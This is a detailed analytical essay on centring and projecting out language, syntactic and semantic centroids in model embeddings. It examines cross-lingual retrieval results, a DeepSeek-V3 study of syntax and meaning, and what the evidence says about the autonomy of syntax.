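Centring made a sentence's language harder to identify, but it is unclear by how much. In the 2019 paper, accuracy on averaged token states fell from 92 to 29 per cent. In a follow-up a year later, Libovický and colleagues report a smaller fall for the same model, from 96 to 85 per cent. The retrieval results are identical in both papers, so the discrepancy probably comes from the classifier experiments. The later experiment covered 73 languages, so guessing would be right less than 2 per cent of the time, and even 29 per cent accuracy would mean that a great deal of information about language remained. If centring had made the averages of all languages exactly equal, a linear classifier could have done no better than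 guess, so the averages must still have differed. With static word vectors, which ignore context, accuracy did fall to chance, from 99.5 to 2.3 per cent for 44 languages.

There is also something circular about the procedure. To subtract the right centroid, the researchers must already know which language each sentence is in.

The retrieval test took a sentence in one language and looked for the closest vector among 3,000 sentences in another. Centring raised the share of correct matches from 77.6 to 83.8 per cent in multilingual BERT, averaged over 30 language pairs, and from 88.3 to 92.3 per cent in XLM-RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind. The shift between languages was therefore preventing some correct matches. It can't have been the main obstacle, though, because centring achieved only about a third of the improvement from a linear map fitted on at most 3,000 translation pairs per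 language pair, which reached 98.3 and 99.6 per cent respectively. Languages in these models seem to differ in how their vectors are arranged by meaning, as well as in where those vectors are centred.

### The same distances, with different results

In *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020) applied centring to the same model and got the opposite result. On Tatoeba, a collection of translated sentences, centring lowered retrieval accuracy in ten of eleven languages and left the other unchanged. Accuracy fell from 75.4 to 73.5 per cent for German and from 61.0 to 51.2 per cent for Vietnamese. Centring also lowered accuracy in all four languages of a second collection.

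They had more success when they shifted only one language's sentence vectors, subtracting that language's centroid and adding the other's, than when they subtracted a centroid from both languages. The shift improved retrieval in eight of the eleven Tatoeba languages and in all four languages of the second collection.

Centring and the variant give the same distances between sentences. If x and y are sentence vectors from languages with centroids a and b, centring compares x − a with y − b, and the variant compares x − a + b with y. The difference between the two vectors is x − y − a + b in both cases. The cosines differ, however, because the variant leaves the large centroid b in both vectors.

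Liu and colleagues attribute the results to errors in the estimated centroids. Centring makes vectors shorter, so the same error in the centroid distorts their cosines more. For example, an error of length 1 at right angles to a vector turns it by about 11 degrees if the vector has length 5, but by about 27 degrees if it has length 2.

This explains why the variant might do better than centring, but not why centring helped in one set of experiments and hurt in the other. The results may differ because Liu and his co-authors averaged over all tokens in a language, which gives long sentences more weight, and then subtracted that average from sentence averages. The test sentences also differed, and neither paper establishes the cause.

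### Matched and mismatched pairs

In November 2026, Zheng and colleagues studied what centring changes in two recent vision-language models, using descriptions of the same images in ten languages. They computed each language's centroid from 2,085 descriptions and tested it on 2,061 others. For every pair of languages, they measured the average cosine between translations (matched pairs) and between descriptions of different images (mismatched pairs). The margin is the difference between these two averages.

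| Average cosine over 45 language pairs | InternVL3.5-14B before | after | Qwen3-VL-8B before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Mismatched pairs | 0.65 | 0.0006 | 0.81 | 0.001 |
| Margin | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.69 |

The fall to 0.0006 is the most striking result in the table but probably the least informative. If the centroids had come from the test descriptions themselves, the dot products across all pairs of descriptions in two languages would have summed to exactly zero. With centroids from 2,085 similar descriptions, the sum should be very close to zero, whatever the model has learned. The matched pairs are more informative. Their cosine stays at 0.67 or 0.69, which arithmetic alone doesn't explain, so translations have a lot in common beyond what all descriptions share.

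Before centring, unrelated Japanese and Spanish descriptions have a high cosine similarity. This similarity must come from something that both languages' centroids contain, because a part that differed between the languages could hardly make unrelated descriptions look alike.

We can use the additive model to estimate how much of a language's centroid is shared with other languages. In this model, the margin grows under centring only because the vectors get shorter. In InternVL it grew by a factor of about 3.7, so the centroid accounted for roughly 73 per cent of a vector's squared length. The mismatched cosine implies that about 65 per cent of the squared length is common to two languages, which leaves about 8 per cent for what distinguishes one language from another. The same calculation gives about 5 per cent for Qwen. These figures are rough because they treat all vectors as equally long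 and combine averages over many layers. But they suggest that a language centroid is mostly a global mean, and that removing a single average for all languages would have produced most of the drop in mismatched similarity.

Language centroids can have large effects even when they are a small part of the representation. Shifting them during generation changes the language in which the model answers, so Zheng and his co-authors preserve them in their own method.

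### Why retrieval could work before centring

Before centring, Qwen's margin between translations and unrelated sentences was only 0.09, but the correct translation was still the closest vector 97.7 per cent of the time. In InternVL, it was the closest 98.7 per cent of the time.

Removing a centroid can change cosine similarities without changing which sentence is retrieved, because retrieval depends only on which candidate ranks first. Suppose both languages have the centroid (0, 0, 3). A query and its translation both have the vector (1, 0, 3), and an unrelated sentence has (0, 1, 3). The query's cosine similarity is 1 with its translation and 0.9 with the unrelated sentence. Subtracting the centroid from each vector changes these to 1 and 0, so the translation still ranks first, and its margin grows from 0.1 to 1.

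To see where centring can change the winner, write the query as a + u and a candidate as b + v, where a and b are the language centroids. Their dot product is

(a + u) · (b + v) = (a · b + u · b) + a · v + u · v

The part in brackets is the same for every candidate and can't affect the order. The last term compares the two contents, which is what we want. The middle term, a · v, gives an advantage to any candidate whose content happens to lie along the query language's centroid, whatever the query is about. Centring removes it. (The lengths of the candidates also affect the cosine, and centring changes those too.)

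This bias seems to have mattered mainly for a few languages. Between English and Hindi, InternVL found the right match 88.5 per cent of the time before centring and 99.97 per cent afterwards. Between English and French, it was already right 99.5 per cent of the time before centring.

All these tests search one language at a time. In a mixed-language collection, a language's centroid does not affect all candidates equally. Suppose English sentences have the centroid (0, 0, 2), German sentences have (0, 0, 0), and the English query is (1, 0, 2). Its German translation, (1, 0, 0), has a cosine of 0.45 with it, while an unrelated English sentence, (0, 1, 2), has a cosine of 0.8. The unrelated sentence ranks higher because it shares the English centroid with the query. In a collection with only German sentences, the translation would easily have ranked first.

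In *SHIFT*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found this in real search systems. For example, they used the embedding model multilingual-e5-large to search a collection in 14 languages with an English query. Every relevant document existed in all 14 languages, yet ten of the top 14 results were irrelevant English documents.

### One direction or several?

A centroid is a single vector, but languages may differ along several directions. Some researchers therefore use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions for each language, ordered by how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along them. They then remove each vector's projection onto the first few directions.

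Jang and his co-authors compared this approach with centring, removing only one direction per language because earlier work had found that one worked best. They also tested their own method, SHIFT, which subtracts the average difference between translations and their English originals from each non-English document and leaves English documents and queries unchanged. The table gives the share of relevant non-English documents that appeared in the top 20 results for English queries, averaged over four benchmarks.

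| Method | embeddinggemma-300m | multilingual-e5-large | bge-m3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.728 | 0.540 | 0.684 |
| Centring each language | 0.745 | 0.660 | 0.673 |
| Removing one direction per language | 0.745 | 0.677 | 0.682 |
| SHIFT | 0.751 | 0.694 | 0.689 |

Centring and direction removal have similar scores, which is to be expected if the mean is large. The decomposition uses uncentred vectors, so a large mean makes the direction with the most squared length close to the centroid's direction. The two methods therefore subtract or project out nearly the same vector, and comparing them provides little evidence about whether languages need more than one direction.

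Both methods helped multilingual-e5-large a great deal and made bge-m3 slightly worse. Jang and colleagues suggest that bge-m3 already aligns its languages well, so the meaning lost by removing a large component outweighs the gain in language neutrality.

SHIFT is the variant Liu and his co-authors preferred in 2020, since the average difference between translations equals the difference between the two centroids. At full strength it again gives the same distances as centring, yet it did better than centring on embeddinggemma and bge-m3, both of which used full strength. This supports the view that cosines become less reliable when centring removes the large common part. But the advantage is small, and the researchers chose the strength for each model using the same benchmarks they report.

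The effect of removing more directions depends on which text the directions come from. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) computed the main directions in English and Japanese word vectors together. The first two separated the languages, so after the top directions were removed, the vectors no longer clustered by language. In a single-language collection, the main directions can't separate languages and are more likely to contain meaning. Ren and colleagues computed theirs from English Wikipedia and removed one, two or three after centring. Removing three instead of two lowered the average score in four of five models. Whitening, which rescales all directions to have equal variance, lowered it in all five, by up to 5.2 percentage points.

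*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses translations to choose which directions to remove. For each mathematics problem, the researchers average its vectors across languages and subtract this average from each version, which leaves only what differs between the translations. They then find the main directions in these differences and remove some of them, sometimes ten or more. Probes retrained after the removal still scored close to 1.

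## What happened when syntactic and semantic centroids were removed in DeepSeek-V3?

Acevedo and colleagues tested whether a sentence vector in DeepSeek-V3 has a part for grammar and a part for meaning that simple arithmetic can remove. In a study they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they compared about 2,000 English sentences with others that had the same grammar or the same meaning. Removing the matching centroids eliminated much of the resemblance. Removing the centroid of an unrelated group usually had a weaker effect, but in some middle layers the effect was surprisingly strong, and the researchers did not explain why.

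### Writing the sentences

The researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 250 POS templates of English statements with 6 to 10 words and no proper nouns. They then asked for up to 100 sentences per template and usually got far fewer. After checking the output by hand, they dropped templates whose sentences were consistently odd or that had fewer than five sentences. This left 2,098 sentences in 96 templates, or about 22 per template.

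Each sentence then needed a syntax twin. Gemini wrote about a quarter of the twins and ChatGPT wrote the rest, with instructions to keep the sequence of tags but completely change the meaning and vocabulary. On average, a sentence and its twin share only about 10 per cent of their words, which is at most one word in sentences this short.

To compare meaning, the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase each sentence loosely, using a different structure. "We must carefully observe the rules" became "The rules must be followed with care". They kept only pairs with a word overlap below 0.65, which left roughly 2,000. This limit is lenient, since the two sentences above share three words, nearly half of each sentence, and pass easily.

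Language models also wrote the six translations of every original sentence. For each language, a native or advanced speaker checked at least 50 random translations, and the team repeated the process until the whole sample was acceptable. The researchers built the held-out centroids from these translations and from the sentences in each template.

### From tokens to vectors

At every layer, the researchers either concatenated or averaged the hidden states of each sentence's last few tokens. The shortest sentence in each dataset limited them to six tokens for syntax and three for meaning.

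Each vector covers only three tokens. If each word is one token, the vectors for our two sentences about rules cover "observe the rules" and "followed with care", which share no words. In the first layers, the vectors can reflect little more than those words. In later layers, they can reflect the whole sentence, because attention has brought in information from earlier positions. Acevedo and colleagues had measured a similar effect in their earlier study of translations. In DeepSeek-V3's first layers, the last token's hidden states were uninformative about the token five positions back. At about 60 to 90 per cent of the model's depth, the hidden states of different tokens were highly informative about each other.

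Using the same number of tokens for every sentence, either three or six, also prevents a common error in which text length affects the similarity between averages. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that averages over more tokens have higher cosines with each other, whatever the texts are about. Averaging keeps what all hidden states have in common and shrinks the rest, so the averages of longer texts end up closer to the common part. In four models trained on code, the ratio of token counts alone explained 52 to 75 per cent of the variation in the apparent similarity between Python programs and programs in other languages.

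Before measuring distances, the researchers clipped the activations at the 5th and 95th percentiles, replacing anything more extreme with the value at the nearer percentile. They did this because some entries in a hidden state can be far larger than the rest and dominate every distance. They also scaled each vector to length 1.

### How the similarity score works

To compute neighbourhood similarity, we take a sentence such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and find the other original sentence with the nearest vector, say "The old farmer slept in a barn". The traveler sentence's twin is about a fox that hid behind a bush, and the farmer sentence's twin might be "A bright lamp hung above the desk". We rank the other twins by their distance from the fox sentence and note the rank of the lamp sentence. If the two sets are arranged in the same way, the lamp sentence ranks first. If the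 arrangement of the originals is unrelated to that of the twins, its expected rank among 2,000 sentences is about 1,000.

The researchers do this for every sentence and average the ranks. They then repeat the procedure in the other direction, starting from nearest neighbours among the twins. If the two average ranks are R₁ and R₂ and each set has N sentences, the score is

similarity = 1 − (R₁ + R₂) / N

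For 2,000 sentences, the score is 0 if both average ranks are 1,000 and 0.999 if both are 1. A score of 0.7 means that the nearest neighbour in one set has an average rank of about 300 in the other. That average can also come from a mixture in which most neighbours rank near the top and the rest are scattered at random.

The score builds on the information imbalance, a measure from *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021). For one direction, the imbalance is twice the average rank divided by N, so 0 means perfect prediction and 1 means none. The two directions can differ: in an example from that paper, a point's nearest neighbour by one distance ranks 7th by a second, while its nearest neighbour by the second ranks 35th by the first. In their study of translations, Acevedo and colleagues kept the directions separate and found, for example, that English sentences predicted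 their translations better than the reverse in DeepSeek-V3's late layers. For the centroid experiments, they average the two directions, so average ranks of 100 and 500 give the same score as two average ranks of 300.

### Why templates produce high scores

Each template has about 22 sentences, so syntactic similarity can be very high even if nothing links a sentence to its own twin. Suppose that in both sets, the 21 nearest neighbours of every sentence are the other sentences with its template, in random order. The farmer sentence then has the same template as the traveler sentence, and the lamp sentence can have any rank from 1 to 21 among the fox sentence's neighbours. Its average rank is 11, so the score is 1 − 22/2,098, or about 0.99.

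So what does a score of 0.7 mean? One possibility is that the nearest neighbour has the right template about 71 per cent of the time and is a random sentence otherwise. But coarser groups could produce the same score. If both sets fall into G equal groups and neighbours are random within a group, the score is about 1 − 1/G:

| Equal groups found in both sets | Average rank among 2,000 sentences | Score |
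|---|---|---|
| 1 (no grouping) | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 250 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 96 | 10 | 0.99 |

Four groups of sentences are enough for a score of 0.75. The vectors could reach it just by separating short sentences from long ones, and sentences that end in a noun from those that don't, without any finer knowledge of grammar. A model that usually finds the exact template could get the same score, so we can't tell from the score alone which is happening. However, a separate probe does recover exact templates from DeepSeek-V3's vectors.

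The sentences aren't grouped by meaning in advance, so paraphrases score well only if the model places a sentence about rules near others on a related subject, such as laws or duties, and does the same with the reworded versions. A syntactic score of 0.7 and a semantic score of 0.7 are therefore not equally hard to reach, and a higher syntactic score doesn't show that the model represents syntax more strongly than meaning.

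As a baseline, the researchers shuffled one of the two sets so that each sentence had an arbitrary partner. Similarity fell to 0 at every layer, which rules out the possibility that any two sets of English sentences would score high. The baseline doesn't show which shared property makes the real pairs similar, because shuffling breaks every connection between paired sentences.

### Similarity from layer to layer

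With concatenated tokens, the similarity between sentences and their syntax twins is above 0.7 in every layer of DeepSeek-V3. Averaging the tokens lowers it in every layer, but it stays above 0.4. We would expect this drop if much of the syntactic information depends on where each kind of word appears, since averaging discards the positions.

The syntactic score is already high in the first layers, before the model has done much processing. Sentences with the same template have determiners, nouns and verbs in the same places, so the starting vectors of "a" and "the" alone could make many of them neighbours. A high score in the first layers is therefore not evidence that the model has analysed a sentence's structure.

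By contrast, the similarity of paraphrases is low in the early layers, rises in the central ones, and stays high until it drops at the last layer. Averaging the tokens raises this similarity, probably because paraphrases express the same content in a different order.

Acevedo and colleagues interpret the rise as the construction of meaning. In their view, early layers represent the sentences' different surface forms, and later layers combine the words into a meaning that both versions share. The three-token limit could also contribute. When "rules" is the last word of one sentence and the second word of the other, only the vector for the sentence ending in "rules" can reflect that word in the earliest layers.

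This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the earlier study found much the same profile with far more text per sentence. It used 1,000 to 3,000 sentence pairs per language from published novels and their translations. Each sentence was 40 to 80 tokens long, and most comparisons averaged the last 20 tokens. Translations into Spanish, Italian, German, French, Dutch and Hungarian all predicted the English neighbourhoods best in the central layers. Averaging more tokens improved prediction in the initial layers, as expected given the limited view, but the central layers still did best.

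The six sets of translations in the newer study also follow the paraphrases' profile, with slightly higher similarity. The researchers leave the difference for later work. Their instructions to the language models may partly explain it, since they asked for "loose" paraphrases with a new structure but, for five of the six languages, "plain and faithful" translations.

### Removing the matching centroid

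To remove syntax, the researchers subtracted each vector's projection onto its template's centroid in both sets, then computed the similarity again. The similarity fell for both concatenated and averaged tokens, by what they call "a significant fraction of the similarity". They plot the new curves but don't give numerical values.

In the additive model, the traveler and farmer sentences are neighbours because their vectors have the same syntactic part. Removing that part leaves only the content, and a sentence about a traveler at an inn isn't especially likely to be close in content to one about a farmer in a barn. Even if the two were close, their twins are about a fox and a lamp, so the closeness wouldn't carry over to the other set.

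The score doesn't fall to about 0, as it should if the centroid contained everything that sentences with the same template have in common. Acevedo and colleagues describe their removals as only partially effective. Some centroids are averages of only five sentences, so they still contain a good deal of unrelated content. The syntactic information may also lie along several directions, and the centroid covers only one.

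A third reason is that the score depends on ranks. Two random vectors with 43,008 entries, the size of six concatenated hidden states, typically have a cosine of about 0.005 or −0.005. If removing the centroids left sentences with the same template at a cosine of only 0.05, that would still be ten times the typical value, enough to make them each other's nearest neighbours and keep the score near 0.99. Real content is far from random, so the effect must be weaker in practice, but a large part of the shared vector could still be gone while the score has barely moved.

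To test the role of meaning, the researchers took the vectors for each sentence and its paraphrase and removed their projections onto the average vector of the six translations. This strongly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, mostly in the central layers, where the similarity had been highest.

The weak effect in the early layers is partly due to the centroids themselves. As the Spanish example showed, English vectors at that depth have almost no component along the vectors of their translations, so there is hardly anything to remove. A sentence and its paraphrase may already be similar there because both contain the English word "rules", but a centroid averaged from translations containing "reglas" and "Regeln" can't remove that similarity.

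The researchers repeated the removal with semantic centroids of one to six languages, averaging over six different selections of languages for each number below six. They found no significant change between four and six languages, whereas in the toy model from earlier, the cosine between the centroid and the shared part would rise from 0.71 to 0.77 over that range. The effect may level off because the part specific to each language is smaller than in the toy model, so that four languages average most of it out. Another possible reason is that the languages' specific parts overlap. For instance, all six centroids lack what is peculiar to English, and a seventh translation wouldn't supply it.

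### Removing the wrong centroid

Removing any centroid from a vector might disturb its neighbourhood, so a fall in similarity isn't enough to show that the centroid represents the intended property. The researchers therefore included a mismatched-centroid control, in which they removed each sentence vector's projection onto the centroid of a different, randomly chosen template or of an unrelated sentence's translations.

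| Similarity measured | Sentence vector | Effect of the wrong centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax twins | averaged tokens | smaller fall than with the right centroid, in all layers |
| Syntax twins | concatenated tokens | smaller fall in the first and last layers, particularly strong effect in the middle |
| Paraphrases | averaged or concatenated tokens | smaller fall than with the right centroid |

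In most of these comparisons, it matters which centroid the researchers remove. The semantic control is particularly useful because the wrong centroid is also an average of six translations in the same six languages. Both removals take out whatever all such averages share, so the additional fall from removing the right centroid must come from something specific to the sentence.

For syntax, the evidence is good with averaged tokens and weaker with concatenated ones. Concatenation gives the highest syntactic similarity, but in the middle layers much of the fall in similarity when centroids are removed could come from something the centroids of different templates share.

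### The same experiment in smaller models

Acevedo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, two open models with about 7 and 12 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. The syntactic results were very similar in all three models.

In all three models, similarity between paraphrases peaked in the inner layers, and removing the semantic centroid lowered that peak. In Gemma3-12b, however, the peak came much earlier, and similarity then dropped to its lowest value in the whole network, which didn't happen in the other two models. So we can't assume that paraphrases are most alike halfway through the network or that the resemblance lasts until the output.

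The three models differ in size and developer, so the main results are unlikely to be specific to DeepSeek-V3. But they all processed the same short sentences, so any quirk of the dataset would affect all three. The earlier study of novels reduces this concern somewhat for semantic similarity. It also found similar layer profiles for translations in three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, but it didn't test syntax or remove any centroids.

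### Why might the wrong centroid have such a strong effect?

Removing one arbitrary direction from a vector with 43,008 entries should barely change the vector, because that direction accounts for an average of 1/43,008 of its squared length. Removing a wrong centroid can have a strong effect only if the centroid overlaps with the vectors of the sentences it is removed from.

The global mean is an obvious source of overlap. It could affect Acevedo and colleagues' results because they scale the vectors to length 1, although they consider their score unaffected by it. The following explanation is an inference that nobody has tested.

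Suppose a sentence has the vector (3, 1, 0), where 3 is the global mean, 1 is the part specific to its own template, and 0 is the part specific to some other template. The centroid of that other template is (3, 0, 1). Removing the projection onto this wrong centroid gives

(3, 1, 0) − (9/10) × (3, 0, 1) = (0.3, 1, −0.9)

The projection removes most of the global mean and leaves the sentence's own syntactic part intact, but it also adds a part of −0.9 from an unrelated template. Without a global mean, the sentence would be (0, 1, 0) and the wrong centroid would be (0, 0, 1), so the removal would change nothing. When the global mean is large, projection removal behaves much like plain subtraction and can introduce new similarities.

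If another sentence with the same template loses a different wrong centroid, the cosine between the two sentences falls from 1 to 0.57. A sentence from a third template that loses the same wrong centroid as the first sentence has a cosine of 0.47 with it, because both have acquired the same unwanted part. In this example the sentence with the right template is still closer, but the margin is small. In real vectors, which also differ in content, the wrong sentence would often become the nearest neighbour. If the twins lost other wrong centroids, the false neighbours in the two sets wouldn't match, and the score would fall.

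The last condition matters because if a sentence and its twin lost the same wrong centroid, both sets would acquire the same false neighbours and the score could even rise, as it did after the subtraction of Spanish translations. The researchers write that they removed the centroid of a randomly picked template from each sentence in a pair, which suggests but doesn't confirm that they picked separately for each sentence. The semantic control raises the same question, since if a sentence and its paraphrase lost the same unrelated centroid, the shared false neighbours would keep the score up and the control's effect would look smaller than it should.

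Removing any centroid removes most of the global mean, and this changes which vectors are neighbours by cosine. That could also affect the score more directly, but we can't predict from this alone whether the score would rise or fall.

A rival explanation, which doesn't involve the global mean, is that the wrong templates share some syntax with the right ones. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "They were constantly monitored within the system" have different templates, but both end in a preposition, a determiner and a noun. In a concatenation of the last six tokens, half of the positions therefore hold the same kinds of words. Removing one template's centroid from the other's sentences would then remove some of the syntax they share. This could explain why concatenated tokens are affected more than averaged ones, but not why the effect is strongest in the middle layers.

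### Is the global mean larger in the middle layers?

The global mean could explain the pattern only if it were especially large in the middle layers relative to the differences between templates. Evidence from other models is mixed on whether it is.

Some of this effect comes from the first token of a text, whose hidden state can become enormous. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging over all tokens in Qwen2 and Phi-3 gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any two words, even random ones, because one early position dominated the average. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that when the first token's hidden state is much longer than the others, one direction must dominate the hidden states of the text, and links this to the middle layers.

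But the first token rarely enters the vectors in the DeepSeek-V3 study. Only a sentence of exactly six tokens could include it among the last six, and clipping would then limit its largest entries. The common part would matter here only if it were also present in later tokens.

Other studies measure how evenly hidden states spread across directions. In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) computed the share of variation that lies along the single most important direction. In decoder-only models, this share was highest in the middle layers. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that effective rank, roughly the number of directions the hidden states substantially use, has a low point in the middle layers of all eight models tested. Both results fit the idea that the vectors become more alike at that depth. The support is indirect,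 though, because Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the mean before computing their score. They therefore found a dominant direction along which the vectors differ, whereas a global mean is what the vectors share.

The most direct evidence suggests that the global mean's share of the hidden states' squared length doesn't peak in the middle layers. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last hidden states of different prompts, and their average cosine roughly equals this share. The average cosine was around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 in Pythia, and it hardly changed from layer to layer. If DeepSeek-V3 behaves like these models, its global mean can't by itself explain why the wrong centroid has its strongest effect in the middle layers.

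The difference between averaging and concatenation is another difficulty for this explanation. In the model that Mitra and Kumar use, each hidden state is a common vector plus independent noise. If the common vector makes up 20 per cent of each token's squared length, it also makes up 20 per cent for six concatenated tokens, but 60 per cent for their average. So the global mean should be more prominent in averaged vectors, yet removing the wrong centroid affected them less. Syntax may be a larger part of the concatenated vectors, so that an unwanted piece of another template's syntax disturbs their neighbourhoods more, but adding this assumption makes the explanation more flexible and therefore less convincing.

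The inference is easy to test, since Acevedo and colleagues estimate that a single similarity curve takes one or two minutes to compute. Researchers could subtract the global mean from all sentence vectors and centroids, then repeat both removals. If the global mean is responsible, removing the wrong centroid should lose most of its effect in the middle layers. They could also measure the cosine between the centroids of different templates at each layer, which should be highest where removing the wrong centroid does the most damage. Acevedo and colleagues already subtract the global mean in their probe experiments, where removing the wrong syntactic centroid makes little difference. This fits the inference, but they report only the best result across all layers for each kind of removal, so we can't tell what happens in the middle layers.

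## Are structure and meaning encoded separately?

Linguists have long disagreed about whether grammar works independently of meaning. Noam Chomsky and other generative linguists defend the autonomy of syntax, the hypothesis that syntax is largely self-contained. The usual example is Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense. In *The autonomy of syntax*, Cheng counts the hypothesis among the most disputed in the field. Functionalist linguists mostly accept that grammar is partly arbitrary but see it as strongly entangled with meaning.

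Acevedo and colleagues looked for a comparable separation in DeepSeek-V3. They subtracted semantic centroids from the vectors of sentences with matching syntax, and syntactic centroids from the vectors of sentences with matching meaning. If the model encodes structure and meaning separately, removing one should not affect similarity in the other. Removing semantic centroids barely changed syntactic similarity, but removing syntactic centroids made the vectors of paraphrases less similar.

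### Removing one and measuring the other

To test whether syntactic information remains after semantic information is removed, the researchers concatenated the vectors of the last three tokens of each sentence, and did the same for its syntax twin. They then removed both vectors' projections onto the original sentence's semantic centroid. The similarity between twins barely changed, and removing an unrelated semantic centroid had about the same effect.

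This test is weaker than it seems. A sentence and its twin have unrelated meanings, so meaning never contributed to the match between the two sets of neighbourhoods. The score should fall only if the semantic centroid also contains syntax, but an average of six translations probably contains little of the English structure. For example, the Spanish translation of "We must carefully observe the rules" ends in a noun and the Turkish one in a verb.

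The researchers also translated only the original sentences, so the twin about the fox lost just its component along the traveler sentence's semantic centroid and probably kept most of its own meaning.

For the reverse test, they used about 1,600 sentences with their paraphrases and averaged the last three tokens, which gives the strongest semantic signal. They removed each original sentence's projection onto its syntactic centroid. Similarity to the paraphrases fell, especially in the central layers, but by much less than when they removed the semantic centroid. Removing the centroid of an unrelated template lowered similarity less, so part of the drop is specific to the sentence's own template. Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b behaved similarly in both tests.

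### Why would losing syntax affect meaning?

Acevedo and colleagues offer an intuition for the asymmetry. Removing the meaning from two sentences leaves their syntax intact, but removing the syntax may also remove something the meaning depends on, such as each noun's position relative to the verb.

"The dog chased the fox" and "the fox chased the dog" differ in meaning only because of word order. Both sentences have the same template, so a syntactic centroid can't encode which animal does the chasing. Removing the centroid's direction from both sentence vectors erases the difference between them only if that difference lies along the centroid.

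A functionalist could explain the result differently. In Construction Grammar, a family of broadly functionalist theories, grammatical patterns have meanings of their own. "She baked him a cake" implies that she meant him to have it, and this idea of transfer comes more from the pattern than from the verb "bake". Averaging many sentences with this pattern would keep the idea of transfer, which would then count as syntax. Removing the centroid would therefore remove some meaning along with the structure.

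Some evidence suggests that models connect structure and meaning during learning. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) trained small models on ordinary text, on text without syntax, and on text without the usual co-occurrences of verbs with other words. It reports that language models use sentence structure to learn what verbs mean, which is called syntactic bootstrapping.

Another possible explanation is that the paraphrases still reflect the syntax of the original sentences. ChatGPT put the sentence about rules into the passive, and it may well have done the same with "We should fairly distribute the tasks", producing something like "The tasks should be shared out with fairness". If sentences with the same template tend to get paraphrases with the same new structure, they will be neighbours in both sets whatever they mean. Part of the "semantic" similarity would then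 be syntactic, and removing the syntactic centroid would lower that similarity without removing any meaning. Nobody has tested this, but comparing the paraphrases' own templates would be a simple way to check.

### When removing syntax helps

The researchers also tested the removals with two probes. The first is a linear classifier that identifies which of the 96 templates a sentence has from the concatenated vectors of its last three tokens. They trained it on the syntax twins and tested it on the original sentences. The second is recall@3, which measures how often a sentence's correct paraphrase is among the three, out of all the paraphrases, whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the sentence's vector. They report only the best layer's result for each entry in the table.

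| Centroid removed | DeepSeek-V3: template | recall@3 | Qwen2-7b: template | recall@3 | Gemma3-12b: template | recall@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Own semantic | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Own syntactic | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Unrelated semantic | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Unrelated syntactic | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

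Removing the semantic centroid lowers recall without affecting template classification, while removing the syntactic centroid reduces classification to 0.10 without lowering recall. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as the best evidence that two functions rely on separate mechanisms. But the classifier wasn't trained on altered vectors, so its low score doesn't yet show that the structural information is gone. It is also unclear what kind of syntax the classifier detects, since syntactic probes may rely on heuristic or statistical cues instead of abstract structure (*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, 2025).

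Surprisingly, removing the syntactic centroid raises recall of paraphrases, even though it makes them less similar by the other measure.

Recall compares a sentence with its own paraphrase, which neighbourhood similarity never does. An unrelated sentence that shares the query's structure can have a higher cosine with the query than the paraphrase does, just as irrelevant English documents outranked relevant ones in other languages in the mixed-language searches. Removing the structure from the query removes the unrelated sentence's advantage.

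If paraphrases also cluster by structure, the same syntactic information raises neighbourhood similarity and lowers recall, so removing it lowers the similarity and raises recall. This would explain the conflict even if removing the syntactic information loses no meaning.

The two measures also differ in ways unrelated to syntax. The researchers subtracted the global mean before computing recall but not before computing neighbourhood similarity. They also report recall only for the best layer. Recall could improve there even if the removal reduces it in the central layers, where similarity fell most.

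Each recall figure comes from a single run. With about 1,600 sentences, a score of 0.85 has a sampling error of roughly 0.01. The gains of 0.05 in DeepSeek-V3 and 0.09 in Gemma3-12b are therefore probably real, but the gain of 0.01 in Qwen2-7b could be chance. Removing an unrelated syntactic centroid didn't help in any model.

### Does this support the autonomy of syntax?

Acevedo and colleagues conclude that syntax and meaning are separable to some degree, and that syntax seems easier to capture independently than meaning is. They consider this compatible with the view that syntax is an autonomous module. They suggest that if further studies find the same, autonomy might be a universal property of linguistic representations that emerges in systems as different as human minds and language models.

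The evidence for partial separation is fairly good, but the evidence for the asymmetry is weak. The asymmetry appears in neighbourhood similarity but not in the probes, and the positive result for syntax came from a test that was almost certain to give one.

The dataset is also poorly suited to testing whether syntax is autonomous. Chomsky's argument depends on sentences that are grammatical but make no sense, whereas the researchers asked for sentences that make sense and dropped templates that kept producing odd ones. The method also can't test the functionalist alternative, because averaging over meanings leaves any meaning that belongs to a syntactic pattern in the syntactic centroid.

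### How much of a vector do the centroids account for?

The researchers also measured how much of each sentence vector lies along its centroids. They first subtracted the global mean of the original sentences from every sentence vector and centroid, so that the part common to all sentences would not count as both syntax and meaning. The syntactic share is the squared cosine between a sentence vector and its syntactic centroid, averaged over all sentences. The semantic share is computed the same way from the semantic centroid, and the residual is the remainder.

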